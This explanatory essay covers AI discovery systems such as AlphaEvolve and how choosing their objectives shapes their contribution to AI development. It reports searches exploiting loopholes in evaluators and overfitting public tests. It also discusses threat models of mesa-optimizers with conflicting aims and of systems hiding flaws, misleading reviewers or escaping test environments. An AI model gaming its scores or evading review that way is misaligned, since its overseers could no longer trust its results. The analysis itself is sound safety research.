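# Choosing the problems for restricted AI discovery systems: how far it controls their contribution to AI development

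## What is a restricted discovery system, and who sets its problems?

A discovery system is an AI system that searches for algorithms, proofs or designs and keeps the candidates that score best on an automatic test. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Mathematicians have used it to look for dense packings and for better bounds on open problems, and Google's engineers have used it on the code that trains its language models. AlphaEvolve does less than a chatbot or a general-purpose agent, because it takes in a program and a way of scoring programs and returns a program with a higher score.

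A restricted discovery system is one that is deliberately limited in what it knows, the kinds of input and output it handles, or the problems people may give it.

### The search loop

The white paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) sums up the division of labour in a diagram in which the human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out "How?". The "what" comes from the operator, the person or organisation that submits objectives to the system. An objective is a problem together with the measure of success that the search has to improve.

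An operator first describes the problem in ordinary language and can add equations or relevant papers. The operator also supplies a seed program, the code from which the search starts. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, this code should already work but leave room for improvement. It can be very crude (functions that return a constant will do), and the operator marks the blocks that the system may rewrite. Finally, the operator provides an evaluator, a program that implements the objective by scoring each candidate. Mathematically, it is a function *h* that takes a candidate and returns one or more numbers, which the search tries to maximize. If the problem is to find the largest graph with some property, *h* runs the candidate, checks that the resulting graph has the property, and returns the graph's size. Other evaluators may run for hours, and may even train a machine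 learning model and measure its performance.

From there the loop runs by itself. A sampler draws a parent program and some earlier attempts from a database and puts them, with their scores, into a prompt. Language models then generate edits, each replacing a piece of the current code. (The 2025 version used two Gemini models, a fast one to produce many suggestions and a stronger one to produce occasional better ones.) The system applies the edits and passes the new program to the evaluator, which can test it on easy cases first and drop it early if it fails. Programs and scores go back into the database, and Google Cloud writes that code that performs better "becomes the parent for the next generation". The database also preserves some variety, partly by keeping separate populations, so that the search does not settle too soon on one approach.

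Google's tutorial for its cloud customers runs this loop on a small problem. The task is to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The seed program puts one circle in the middle, eight in a ring around it, sixteen in a wider ring and the last near a corner. It then grows the circles until they touch a neighbour or the border. The evaluator returns the sum of the radii. If two circles overlap or one sticks out of the square, it instead returns minus infinity and a note on what went wrong, which feeds into later prompts. Early candidates tend to score between 0.8 and 1.0. Later ones do better, typically because circles near the corners and edges have room to grow.

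The loop favours programs that get a higher number from the evaluator, whatever the problem. If the tutorial's evaluator had returned the smallest radius instead of the sum of the radii, the same search would have moved towards circles of equal size. Google's second exercise keeps the same search pattern but uses a seed program that plans a tour of 50 cities and a score that rises as the tour gets shorter.

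The models cannot rewrite the evaluator, so no candidate can change how it is scored, but candidates can still exploit loopholes in the scoring. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and found what they call a "cheating phenomenon". When an evaluator checked a condition on a whole function, such as being positive everywhere, only at separate points, the search could exploit what was left unchecked. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, found something similar in open-source systems of the same general design. They took programs that had done well on the public tests of programming contests and scored them again on private ones. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, and one program lost 1,610 rating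 points on the private tests although its public score had gone up. AlphaEvolve was not among the four, but it also depends on a score. The evaluator is therefore a better guide to what such a search will produce than the operator's description of the problem.

Operators also affect how well the search does. Georgiev and colleagues report that setting up a problem took them up to a few hours on average, and that experts in a subject always got much better results than other users. One experiment was on Nikodym sets, a kind of point set in finite geometry that mathematicians want to make as small as possible. In a plane of *q*² points, AlphaEvolve at first left out only on the order of *q* log *q* points. When the researchers added to the prompt that about *q*^(3/2) points could be left out, which is far more for large *q*, the search found constructions that did so. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*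 (2026) calls this side of the work *intentmaking*. The experts in that study spent many months on it, finding out which hidden constraints and scores led to valid solutions. Both timescales can be right if a few hours are enough to get a problem running and the rest of the time goes into learning what to ask for.

### Three kinds of limit

Domain restriction means limiting what a system knows, or what kinds of input and output it handles, for example to mathematics and code. Restricting a system's objectives leaves its abilities unchanged but rules out some of the problems people could give it. Google DeepMind built three discovery systems between 2022 and 2025 that differ a great deal in what they know and in the kinds of input and output they handle, but rather little in how their objectives are limited.

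| System | What it knows | What its interface accepts | Which objectives it can take |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor (2022) | Only what it learns from number puzzles | One kind of mathematical object, the tensor | Fewest multiplications, or another reward that the user defines |
| FunSearch (2023) | What a code-tuned language model knows | One short Python function and a quick evaluator | Any single score that the evaluator can compute |
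| AlphaEvolve (2025) | What leading general-purpose language models know | Whole files of code in any language, and slow evaluators | Any score or set of scores that the evaluator can compute |

AlphaTensor has the tightest domain restriction of the three. It contains no pretrained language model, and Google DeepMind (2022) started it without any knowledge of existing methods for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). A fixed three-dimensional grid of zeros and ones, called a tensor, can represent the multiplication of two matrices. Splitting the tensor into *R* simple pieces gives a method that needs *R* multiplications. AlphaTensor treats this as a single-player game in which every move removes one piece and loses one point, so the method with the fewest multiplications scores highest. The system can only take in tensors and output their pieces.

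Changing AlphaTensor's objective nevertheless took one extra term. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, replaced the reward *r* with *r* + λ*b* and left the rest of the game unchanged. Here *b* is the negative of the time the finished algorithm takes on a chosen chip, counted only at the end of the game, and λ is a weight the user picks. With "zero prior hardware knowledge", AlphaTensor then found algorithms tailored to an Nvidia graphics processor and others tailored to Google's TPU, both common in machine learning.

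*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which moved from tensors to programs. An operator supplies an evaluator and a first version of one function, and a language model, Codey, proposes new versions. The paper describes Codey as a model from the PaLM 2 family, Google's general language models of the time, with further training on code. The limit on knowledge was therefore looser than Novikov and colleagues' later description of FunSearch's models as trained solely on code suggests. The interface was more restrictive, since FunSearch evolved 10 to 20 lines at a time and a single evaluation had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor.

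AlphaEvolve removed most of the remaining restrictions. It handles hundreds of lines of code, its evaluators can run for hours on AI chips, and it improves as its underlying language models improve. It still requires that a program be able to grade the answer, which excludes problems that need experiments by hand. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the post that announced the system, describes its scope as any problem whose solution can be written as an algorithm and verified automatically.

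In all three systems, the user sets the objective, within the limits of what the interface can express. This kind of search loop can run without information about a problem's purpose, and it has no step for rejecting a problem. Any limit on objectives therefore has to come from rules for the system's users or from a check added before the search begins.

### How a better algorithm reaches AI development

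An AI-advancing objective is one whose solution would make AI models more capable, or cheaper or faster to build or run. Training a large model means repeating a small number of operations an enormous number of times, so a modest saving in one of them adds up. For example, a better rule for cutting a large matrix multiplication into blocks shortens the whole training run. Inference code, which runs a finished model for its users, offers the same kind of saving, for instance in the attention step, which relates the parts of a text to each other. In chip design, a simpler circuit takes up less area and draws less power. In data centre scheduling, a better rule for assigning jobs reduces the number of stranded processors, which sit idle because their machine has run out of memory. Google has used AlphaEvolve on all four kinds of problem. A more direct approach is to have the evaluator train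 a model and score it. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the language model proposes extra layers and a different training method for an image classifier, and the evaluator measures the accuracy of the result. Such a search could produce a more capable model, whereas the other approaches mostly lower costs.

The score alone can determine whether a problem lies on one of these routes. A matrix multiplication algorithm that uses fewer multiplications is a mathematical result, but it may not run faster on any actual machine. When Fawzi and colleagues rewarded running time instead, some of the winning algorithms used more additions than the standard fast method and still beat it, because the compiler could merge the operations efficiently. An algorithm tuned to one of the two chips did less well on the other. The tensor stayed the same, but changing the score to running time made the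 search useful for AI. Similarly, Romera-Paredes and colleagues studied bin packing, the problem of fitting items into containers, as a classic exercise and mentioned job scheduling as a possible use. Novikov and colleagues then wrote data-centre scheduling as bin packing with two quantities, processor time and memory. Other problems seem unrelated to AI development. AlphaEvolve found a way to arrange 593 equal spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record, and it is hard to see how a developer of language models would use it.

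### Owners, operators and two views of the risk

The owner of a discovery system is the organisation that built it and decides who may use it. An owner is often an operator too, as Google is when its engineers run AlphaEvolve on Google's own code. People outside the owner can also help choose the problems. Most of the mathematical discoveries in the white paper concern open problems that two outside mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, suggested to Google DeepMind, and both also advised on how to formulate them for the system. InfoQ (2026) reported that by July 2026 any Google Cloud customer could run AlphaEvolve on their own code. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* makes those customers responsible for designing and building the evaluator, so the owner supplies the search while people it may know little about decide what counts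 as an improvement.

There are two views of what keeps such a system safe. The first is that restricting its domain is enough, because a system that handles only mathematics and code cannot persuade anyone, order materials or act in the world. Whatever problem an operator submits, the system returns code or a mathematical object, which people can inspect and test before they use it.

Supporters of the second view think the important question is who may set the objectives, because one operator can use a search to pack circles and another can use the same search to cut the cost of training AI models. They want objective governance, meaning rules on which objectives may be submitted, who may submit them and who reviews them.

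## What problems have the owners of these systems chosen?

Google was using an early version of AlphaEvolve on its own data centres at least a year before it announced the system. Novikov and colleagues wrote in the May 2025 announcement that AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule had been in production "for over a year", so the rule must have gone live by spring 2024. General access for customers began only on 9 July 2026, according to the trade publication The Stack. For more than two years, Google could set AlphaEvolve whatever problems it liked, while most other people could not use it.

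### Google's own uses of AlphaEvolve

The table lists internal uses that Google has made public. The 2025 results come from the white paper by Novikov and colleagues, the compiler result from *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026), and the last two from a May 2026 post by Novikov and colleagues. Google measured all the figures itself, with Cornell University as a partner on the compiler work.

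| Made public | Objective | Reported result | Basis of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Assign jobs to machines in data centres | 0.7% of Google's computing resources recovered | Simulator, then the live fleet |
| May 2025 | Divide up matrix multiplications when training Gemini | Kernel 23% faster, training time down 1% | Real TPU chips |
| May 2025 | Speed up attention code for a model in heavy use | 32% faster, and 15% for the code around it | One configuration on GPUs |
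| May 2025 | Shrink an arithmetic circuit in a TPU | Unnecessary bits removed, no figure | Designers' check that the circuit still worked |
| January 2026 | Make compiled programs smaller | 8.79% smaller on average | More than ten of Google's programs |
| May 2026 | Reduce extra writing in the Spanner database | 20% less | Not stated |
| May 2026 | Design a circuit for next-generation TPUs | No figure | Not stated |

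The scheduling result has the best support. When a job arrives, Google's scheduler has to pick a machine for it, ideally without leaving processors idle for lack of memory. AlphaEvolve started from the rule already in use and found a very short replacement. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processor time that the job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory. The machine's score is −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*), and machines with higher scores get higher priority. The sum of the last two terms is smallest when *c* and *m* are equal, so the rule favors machines where the job would take the same share of both free resources. A machine on which the job takes 10% of each scores −2.2. If the job takes 10% of the processor time but 50% of the memory, the score is −5.8.

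The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads. Google's engineers then tested AlphaEvolve's rule on recent workloads not used in the search, installed it across the fleet and measured the effect again. They chose it over a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and people could read and debug it. The rule only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found able to run the job, so a poor rule would waste capacity without breaking anything.

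The second objective was to speed up a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. Google's engineers collected the matrix sizes that users of the kernel actually ran, gave half to the search and kept the other half for testing. The evaluator timed each candidate on real TPUs. Making the kernel 23% faster cut Gemini's training time by only 1%, because training involves a great deal of other work. If a kernel takes up a share *p* of the training time and becomes *k* times as fast, the total time falls by *p*(1 − 1/*k*). With *k* = 1.23 and a fall of 1%, *p* is roughly 5%, so even an infinitely fast version of this kernel would have saved only about 5% of the training time.

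The other two results from 2025 are weaker evidence of a practical effect. Novikov and colleagues had human experts confirm that the faster attention code was correct, but described building such optimizations into compilers as future work. They also acknowledged, in a detail left out of the public announcement, that tools used later in the chip design process had independently found the circuit saving, so the chip would probably have had it anyway.

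By May 2026 Google's engineers were using AlphaEvolve as a regular tool in TPU design. In a post that month, Novikov and colleagues quote Jeff Dean, a chief scientist at Google, who describes a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into the silicon of the next generation. It is unclear whether this was a new circuit or the one from the year before, and without a figure for area or power it is hard to tell how much it matters. They also credit AlphaEvolve with finding better rules for managing caches, which hold recently used data close at hand, in two days, when people had previously needed months. In Spanner, Google's database, AlphaEvolve improved the rules for merging stored data. This reduced write amplification, the amount of data written to storage compared with the amount in the original request. The saving benefits everything that runs on the database and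 has no particular connection to AI.

### One compiler project, two kinds of objective

The post's claim that compiler work made software "nearly 9%" smaller probably refers to Magellan, a system that uses AlphaEvolve to rewrite parts of a compiler. A compiler often has to decide whether to replace a call to a function with the function's own code, which can make a program larger or smaller. Magellan's rule for this decision made programs 8.79% smaller on average than the standard hand-written rule did. But Google was already using a neural network for this decision, which achieved 8.52% on the same programs, so Magellan's improvement over it was about a quarter of a percentage point. Magellan's rule was also only 143 lines of ordinary code, which engineers can maintain without building a neural network into the compiler.

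Chen and colleagues also set Magellan the harder objective of making programs run faster. A search that started from a rule of never replacing a call stalled at 2.4% below the hand-written rule. A second search from the same start, with a newer Gemini model, had still not beaten the hand-written rule after about a week. They then started the newer model from the first search's best program, and the result beat the hand-written rule by 0.61%. The improvement was partly due to the researchers' decision to try again from a better starting point.

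Two other objectives in the same paper concern XLA, a compiler for machine learning. The first was to choose the most efficient of many equivalent ways to carry out a computation, and Magellan's rule did 7% better than hand-designed ones. The second was to divide a model's computation among many TPUs without exceeding a memory limit. A week of search produced results comparable to the top entries in a public contest, though the method was not yet part of the full compiler. Smaller programs help Google fit software onto phones, while dividing work better among TPUs helps it run large AI models.

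### Mathematics and science

Besides the four engineering problems, the 2025 white paper reports on more than 50 in mathematics. AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Google measured these results too, but it published the constructions, so any mathematician can check them, whereas nobody outside the company can check the results from its data centres.

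The 2026 post adds many scientific uses, and several of them are improvements to AI models. AlphaEvolve helped reduce one kind of error by 30% in a model that corrects DNA sequencing data. It also improved a neural network that looks for workable settings for an electricity grid, raising its success rate from 14% to over 88%. Both count as AI-advancing objectives, although they are far from training a better language model.

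Some uses fall outside both groups. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies the search to computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. The computation runs on a chip made for AI, but the immediate benefit is privacy.

### Meta and Nvidia

Other companies have built search systems for similar engineering problems. The paper *KernelEvolve* (2025) and a shorter engineering post, *KernelEvolve* (2026), describe how Meta automates kernel writing, mainly for the models that choose which advertisements people see. An engineer names an operation, a type of chip and a performance goal. Language models then write candidate kernels, and the search continues until it reaches the goal, uses up its budget or stops making progress. The score is the running time of the standard compiled code divided by that of the candidate, or zero if the candidate returns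 wrong answers.

Meta reports that kernels for its own workloads ran between 1.25 and 17 times as fast as the standard code. The gains for whole models were smaller. One advertising model handled over 60% more requests on Nvidia GPUs, so the same traffic needs over a third fewer GPUs. Another trained with over 25% more throughput on MTIA, Meta's own AI chip, which cuts training time by about a fifth. But each figure is for a single model, and Meta runs more than 1,500 models to rank advertisements. Meta also reports a 4.6-fold gain on the attention step of Llama-3.1-8B, one of its language models. Engineers can evidently use the same system to speed up a language model by naming a different operation.

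Meta has given a companion system the more direct objective of producing better models, whereas KernelEvolve mostly makes existing models run more efficiently. *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026) describes an agent that proposes changes to advertising models, launches the training runs and learns from the results, while people oversee the main strategic decisions. Meta claims that the agent doubled average accuracy over a baseline across six models, but this is hard to interpret because accuracy in the ordinary sense cannot double from a baseline above 50%.

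Nvidia picked a target that engineers had already worked on for months. In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked a coding agent to raise the throughput of attention on the company's B200 chip. The evaluator checked each candidate kernel's output against a reference program and gave it zero if it was wrong. Otherwise it measured how many trillions of operations the chip completed per second at several text lengths. The agent worked for seven days without human help, tried more than 500 ideas and produced 40 successive versions. In Nvidia's tests, the best version was up to 3.5% faster than cuDNN, Nvidia's own library, and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, the leading open-source alternative. On some of the shorter texts, the difference was within measurement error. The agent then took another 30 minutes to adapt the kernel to a variant of attention that many newer models use,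 where it was up to 7% faster than cuDNN.

Meta's 17-fold gain and Nvidia's 3.5% come from very different comparisons. Meta's figure, its largest, is for one operation on its own chip, measured against code that a general compiler had produced. Nvidia measured its gain against code that specialists had tuned by hand for the chip it used. An announced gain is hard to judge without knowing what the older code was like, as Google's compiler result also shows.

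Both companies relied at least partly on other firms' language models. Nvidia's agent, which it also used for ordinary software engineering, ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. For this project, Chen and colleagues gave the agent chip manuals, existing kernels and a scoring function, but did not modify it. KernelEvolve can use Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 as well as Meta's own models.

### What a saving of 1% is worth

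Much of the motive is financial. *KernelEvolve* puts the value of even marginal kernel improvements at "multi-million dollar" reductions in Meta's operating costs. The reasoning fits in a short formula. If an owner spends *C* a year on computing, and a search reduces the bill by a fraction *s*, the saving is worth *sC* a year. With *K* for the cost of the search, the net value in the first year is

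*V* = *sC* − *K*.

Suppose *s* is 1%. Before subtracting the cost of the search, an owner with a $5 billion bill saves $50 million, and an owner with a $500,000 bill saves $5,000. These and the other dollar figures below are illustrative.

A search does not necessarily cost more when its owner has a larger computing bill. Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples from its language models, and that spending around 100 compute-hours on testing one candidate is feasible. Testing 1,000 candidates this thoroughly would use 100,000 compute-hours, or $100,000 at one dollar an hour. To recover that within a year, the larger owner would have to cut its bill by 0.002% and the smaller one by 20%. Many searches are far cheaper, especially in mathematics, where an evaluator may need only seconds. But when evaluations are expensive, companies that already spend a great deal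 on computing, including the leading AI developers, have a strong advantage.

The formula leaves out people's time, such as the months that experts in the *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* study spent setting up their problems. It also leaves out savings in labour. Meta estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimize a kernel for one type of chip. The formula also doesn't show how long a saving lasts. New chips arrive every 12 to 18 months at Meta and make old kernels obsolete, so a gain on one generation may have to make up quickly for the resources used to find it.

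It also counts every benefit as a reduction in spending. Google said its scheduling gain let it run more tasks on the same machines, so it may have done more computing for the same money. Some of that extra computing could go to training AI models and some to other jobs in its data centres. A new kernel can also let a chip fully run a model that it could not before. When Meta's MTIA chip lacked kernels for some early steps of an advertising model, Meta had to run those steps on separate servers. The slowest 1% of requests then took at least 97 milliseconds, compared with 61 when the steps ran before the request reached the chip's servers. Getting a model into service sooner may be worth more to Meta than the electricity a new kernel saves.

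The results may bring a further benefit if they improve the next search. Meta uses records of successful KernelEvolve runs to train smaller models that write kernels with fewer attempts. Google's faster kernel helps to train Gemini, which powers AlphaEvolve. A 1% reduction in training time is small, and the published figures do not show how much either feedback loop has sped up later work. Still, a formula for one year's bill cannot include this kind of gain.

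Nvidia's case is different because it sells chips to the companies that pay for the computing. Faster attention makes its chips more attractive even if its own spending on computing stays the same. *V* is the value to the owner alone, so it leaves out any harm that faster AI development might do to everyone else.

### How far to trust the published lists

The number of problems AlphaEvolve has worked on in each field is a poor measure of the effort spent there. The white paper covers more than 50 mathematical problems and four in engineering, but Novikov and colleagues could set up most of the mathematical experiments in a matter of hours. The scheduling problem needed a simulator of Google's data centres, followed by tests and a rollout across the whole fleet. Readers cannot work out what share of the effort went into AI, because neither the white paper nor the 2026 post breaks down computing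 time or staff by objective.

Owners also have reasons to be selective about what they report. The white paper's engineering section describes four successes and no failures, and Magellan's account of its stalled searches is unusual in this literature. A company may keep quiet about a training method that gives it a lead over competitors. The 2026 post devotes a paragraph to Spanner and the compiler, but mentions "neural network building blocks", synthetic data and safety measures for frontier models only in passing and gives no figures for them. Better building blocks and training data could both make language models more capable, so these may be the uses that matter most for AI development. Work on safety measures for the same models could reduce risk.

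Publicity can increase the share of AI-advancing objectives among published problems. Google Cloud uses the scheduling, Gemini and chip results to advertise AlphaEvolve to businesses, which gives Google a reason to feature its infrastructure work prominently. Mathematicians, meanwhile, routinely publish their results. Owners probably keep some AI-advancing objectives secret, but there is no good way to estimate how many, or to tell whether the published mix overstates or understates their share.

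In May 2025, Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* quoted Huan Sun of Ohio State University, who wanted a broader community to test AlphaEvolve before she would trust the reported results. Her concern now applies much less to the method, because outside users have since run AlphaEvolve on their own problems and Nvidia has obtained gains with a related search. It still applies to the savings inside Google. Google's own documents also differ on some details. For example, Google reported that AlphaEvolve replaced "several months" of engineering work on the Gemini kernel in its white paper, but weeks in its announcement.

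The lists are also incomplete by Google's own account. In the 2026 post, Google thanks some forty people for leading applications of AlphaEvolve, "among many other users", and describes only a selection of their work. Google's announcements also come late. In April 2025 it had not yet announced AlphaEvolve, although the system's scheduling rule had been running across the company's data centres for about a year. A similar delay today would hide any problems Google's engineers have given the system since the autumn of 2025.

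## Does restricting the domain limit the risk by itself?

The idea of making an advanced AI system safer by keeping it to technical subjects is older than AlphaEvolve. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a version called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which examine what a model is computing internally, to check that its computation never involves anything else. Hubinger hoped that such a model would be much less able to deceive people, because it would have no detailed representation of how they behave. He cites an earlier post, *Thoughts on Human Models* by Kumar and Garrabrant, for the general case against giving AI systems such a representation.

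The case for domain restriction comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. A system without models of people cannot plan to manipulate them.
2. A system confined to formal problems has few ways to act.
3. Therefore its risk is bounded.

Neither work goes this far. Hubinger writes that confining a model's thoughts to its own subjects "isn't quite sufficient", and Kumar and Garrabrant say their arguments are "not intended to be decisive".

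Two broader works support parts of the argument. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that many AI services with bounded tasks could together do whatever people might want from a single all-purpose agent. It lists ways to limit what each service knows and can do, but does not claim that any of them is enough. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, argues for "Tool AI", which stays controllable because it lacks at least one of three properties: autonomy, generality and very high capability. It counts the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which is capable but narrow, among the least problematic systems. Aguirre compares the alternative to a pet tiger and a tool to a chainsaw, which has no will of its own but can still cause serious injury.

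### Systems that know nothing about people

Kumar and Garrabrant use "human model" to mean roughly anything a system has learned about what people want, approve of or how they think. They imagine asking a very capable system to design public transport for a new city. Its developers first test it on invented cities, and the plans look sensible and come with supporting arguments. A plan that looks good is more likely to be good if the system knows only about transport, because a system that also knows how people judge such plans could produce one that looks good only because it suits the reviewers.

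Bayes' rule makes the reasoning explicit. Suppose that a share *g* of the system's plans are good, that every good plan passes review, and that a bad plan passes with probability *f*. Then a plan that has passed is good with probability

*g* / (*g* + (1 − *g*)*f*).

If half of the plans are good and one bad plan in ten gets through, 91% of the approved plans are good. If the system knows its reviewers well enough to get half of its bad plans past them, that drops to 67%. These numbers are illustrative, and the argument depends only on knowledge of the reviewers raising *f*, the share of bad plans that get through.

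Kumar and Garrabrant call this the problem of independent audits, and they acknowledge that removing the human model doesn't eliminate it. Developers who reject a bad plan, adjust the system and try again gradually select for whatever gets past them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than the pressure inside a system that has learned to aim at approval.

They also worry about bugs. If a programmer gets the sign of an objective wrong, a system whose objective concerns abstract puzzles will do something useless, whereas one that represents human preferences might pursue the opposite of what people want. A good model of human psychology would also help a faulty system hide its activities or find loopholes that people overlook when they secure a computer.

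These are good reasons to think a system without human models is safer, but they support a weaker claim than the premise might suggest. Planned manipulation requires some idea of the person being manipulated, but a system can mislead people without one. AlphaEvolve, for example, exploited loopholes in mathematicians' evaluators without needing a theory of the mathematicians. Breaking into a computer may likewise require only knowledge of software.

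It is also hard to keep information about people out of the training material. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles contain some information about their designers, and designing a transport system requires knowing what suits its passengers. If people inspect and correct a system's reasoning, the system may also learn what they look for. A developer who wants to avoid human models may therefore have to give up some oversight.

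### Few ways to act

Drexler gives the best support for the premise about action. A system cannot use information that never reached it, in training or afterwards, and it cannot pass such information on to other systems. It can infer some things it was never given, but only within limits. Drexler notes that nothing could work out the contents of a Wikipedia article from physics without any language. These limits hold even if nobody understands how the system works internally, because people can control what goes into and out of it.

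AlphaTensor fits this description well. It takes in tensors and outputs their pieces, and it is hard to imagine how a system could act on the world through that channel. Code is different because a program acts as soon as somebody runs it. AlphaEvolve's evaluators routinely run its candidates, so a candidate could in principle exploit a flaw in the computer that tests it. Successful candidates can also be deployed, as when Google installed AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule across its data centres. That rule is short and only ranks machines, so its effects are easy to contain. A long program with many effects would be harder to check.

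Hubinger also warns that a model that considers only what is in its sandbox could still create other models that consider things outside it. His main concern is mesa-optimizers, which are models that carry out a search of their own. He suggests that developers either prevent such searches or ensure they are myopic, meaning that the model judges each output by a fixed standard rather than by its later consequences. He thinks that without one of these safeguards, the best-performing STEM AIs would probably, in the theoretical limit, pursue aims that conflict with people's. His version of STEM AI therefore depends on working transparency tools as well as on the choice of subjects.

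The same difficulty can arise without any hidden search, because an operator may ask a discovery system to create other models, and a limit on the system's own domain does not carry over to those models. For example, an evaluator that trains an image classifier could train a language model instead if the operator changed the seed program and the dataset. The search would still handle only code and scores, but the resulting model would learn whatever was in its training data, including a good deal about people.

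### Harm by behaviour and harm by use

The argument depends on the assumption that a system can do harm only through its own behaviour. Its conclusion therefore doesn't follow, even if both premises hold completely and the system knows nothing about people, can act only by returning answers, and never returns a wrong one.

Harm by behaviour happens when a system does something its operator did not want, such as misleading a reviewer, hiding a flaw in a program or breaking out of its test environment. Harm by use happens when the system does what its operator wanted and people then use the correct answer in a way that hurts somebody. Restricting the domain is a reasonable defence against harm by behaviour, but it does almost nothing to reduce harm by use within the permitted subjects. Inspecting the answer doesn't help much with harm by use, since a correct answer has no flaw to find. Inspection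 may even increase this harm, because people adopt a result more readily when they can prove that it works.

Some of the permitted subjects are dangerous. A chapter of Keep The Future Human notes that a rich person with bad intentions could already hire chemists to design new chemical weapons, but would have to find them and persuade them to help. A capable and obedient AI tool would remove that obstacle, and designing a toxic molecule takes knowledge of chemistry rather than psychology. Aguirre thinks such risks are "probably" manageable, so long as the tools remain about as powerful as today's best and developers control access to them.

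Drexler likewise describes AI services as neutral in their possible applications, and warns that people could use them to do deliberate harm or to build dangerous agents. Kumar and Garrabrant consider whether people would benefit from a superhuman theorem prover, or from a system that could plan manufacturing atom by atom. They write that it isn't obvious that giving everyone access, or only a few people, would lead to a future that realizes those people's values.

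For AI development, the most relevant warning comes from Hubinger. He writes that technology produced with STEM AI could make advanced AI much easier to build without making it any more likely to be aligned, meaning that it does what people intend. STEM AI would also be the only proposal on his list that could not help with alignment research, since its safety depends on its never thinking about people. His tentative remedy is to concentrate the system on applications that might help with alignment, such as whole-brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. He doubts how feasible or useful this would be. But the remedy is a choice of objectives, and it comes from the author of the purest version of domain restriction. (His worry about alignment research applies less to AlphaEvolve, which Google says it has used on safety measures for its most advanced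 models.)

Drexler's account of AI research explains how harm by use could become large even if every system is narrow. AI research consists of separate technical tasks, such as developing training algorithms, searching for better model designs and designing chips, and none of them needs an agent that can do everything. If specialized systems automated more and more of these tasks, improvements in one would help with the others. Drexler thinks this is the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI technology at an accelerating rate. He is fairly optimistic that people could control the process. But if he is right about the path, the system that speeds up AI development most might have no knowledge of people and no goals of its own.

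Aguirre faces a particular problem because the chapter in Keep The Future Human assumes caps on computing power to prevent superintelligence. If a cap counts the arithmetic operations in a training run, a faster kernel that performs the same operations doesn't affect it. But a training method that needs half as many operations to produce the same model gives a developer the equivalent of twice as much training under the same cap. A narrow tool that Aguirre would allow could find such a method, and so weaken the cap his proposal relies on to rule out more dangerous systems.

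### AlphaEvolve's general-purpose models

AlphaEvolve is not restricted in the sense relevant to the argument, because its edits come from Gemini models, which Google trains for general use on a vast amount of human writing. Kumar and Garrabrant thought that training on human text and video was much more likely to produce models of humans than training in an automatically generated virtual world. AlphaTensor, which learned only from number puzzles, comes close to what they recommended. AlphaEvolve is restricted mostly by its interface, and even there, the explanations and papers that operators add to the prompt contain traces of the people who wrote them.

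A restricted interface can still help limit the risk when the model behind it has broad knowledge. Drexler argues that a bounded task does not require bounded knowledge, and gives the example of machine translation. A good translator has to know about sport, law and chemistry, because people write about all of them, yet a translation program only turns text in one language into text in another. Similarly, Gemini's knowledge of history or psychology need not matter if AlphaEvolve uses the model only to propose better ways of packing circles.

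The comparison is weak in one respect, because Gemini acquired its abilities before it became part of AlphaEvolve. Drexler expects developers to train each system for its own task while trying to save computing power, so that unrelated abilities, which take resources to maintain, tend to drop out. He compares this with vehicle design, where optimizing a racing car produces something that cannot carry a busload of passengers. AlphaEvolve's evaluator selects among candidate programs but does not change the models that write them, so Gemini keeps whatever ability to deceive it has. Four years after his report, in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler judged that the report's general picture of AI development still fitted reality quite well, but that technologies based on language models had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated".

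A better argument for AlphaEvolve's interface starts from Kumar and Garrabrant's suggestion that some safety techniques might work without human models if developers replaced human feedback with an independent algorithm. AlphaEvolve's evaluator is an algorithm of this kind. Candidate programs survive by scoring well, so nothing in the search favours a persuasive comment in the code over an efficient loop. An engineer who reads the winning program afterwards is therefore a fairly independent check, even though the model that wrote it contains a lot of information about engineers.

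This advantage depends on the evaluator, which the operator writes. Drexler proposes that machine learning systems could learn from text and video to predict what people approve of. He wants these predictors for safety, for instance to flag plans that people would find unacceptable. But a predictor of human responses is a program that returns a number, and AlphaEvolve can maximize any number that a program can compute. An operator could ask for a program that writes advertisements and use a predictor to score how persuasive they are. The search would then optimize for influence over people, even though the interface only handles code and the submission has the same format as a mathematical problem.

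Other discovery systems have even looser limits. Nvidia's coding agent was general-purpose, and it produced narrow results on attention because it was given a narrow assignment.

### Small gains and the people who adopt them

A defender of domain restriction can reply to the point about harm by use that single optimizations are small and that they have no effect until people decide to adopt them. Drexler comes nearest to this reply when he distinguishes basic AI research from applications. He argues that improving an algorithm need not affect the world directly, because people still have to build something with it, and most of the risk arises at that stage.

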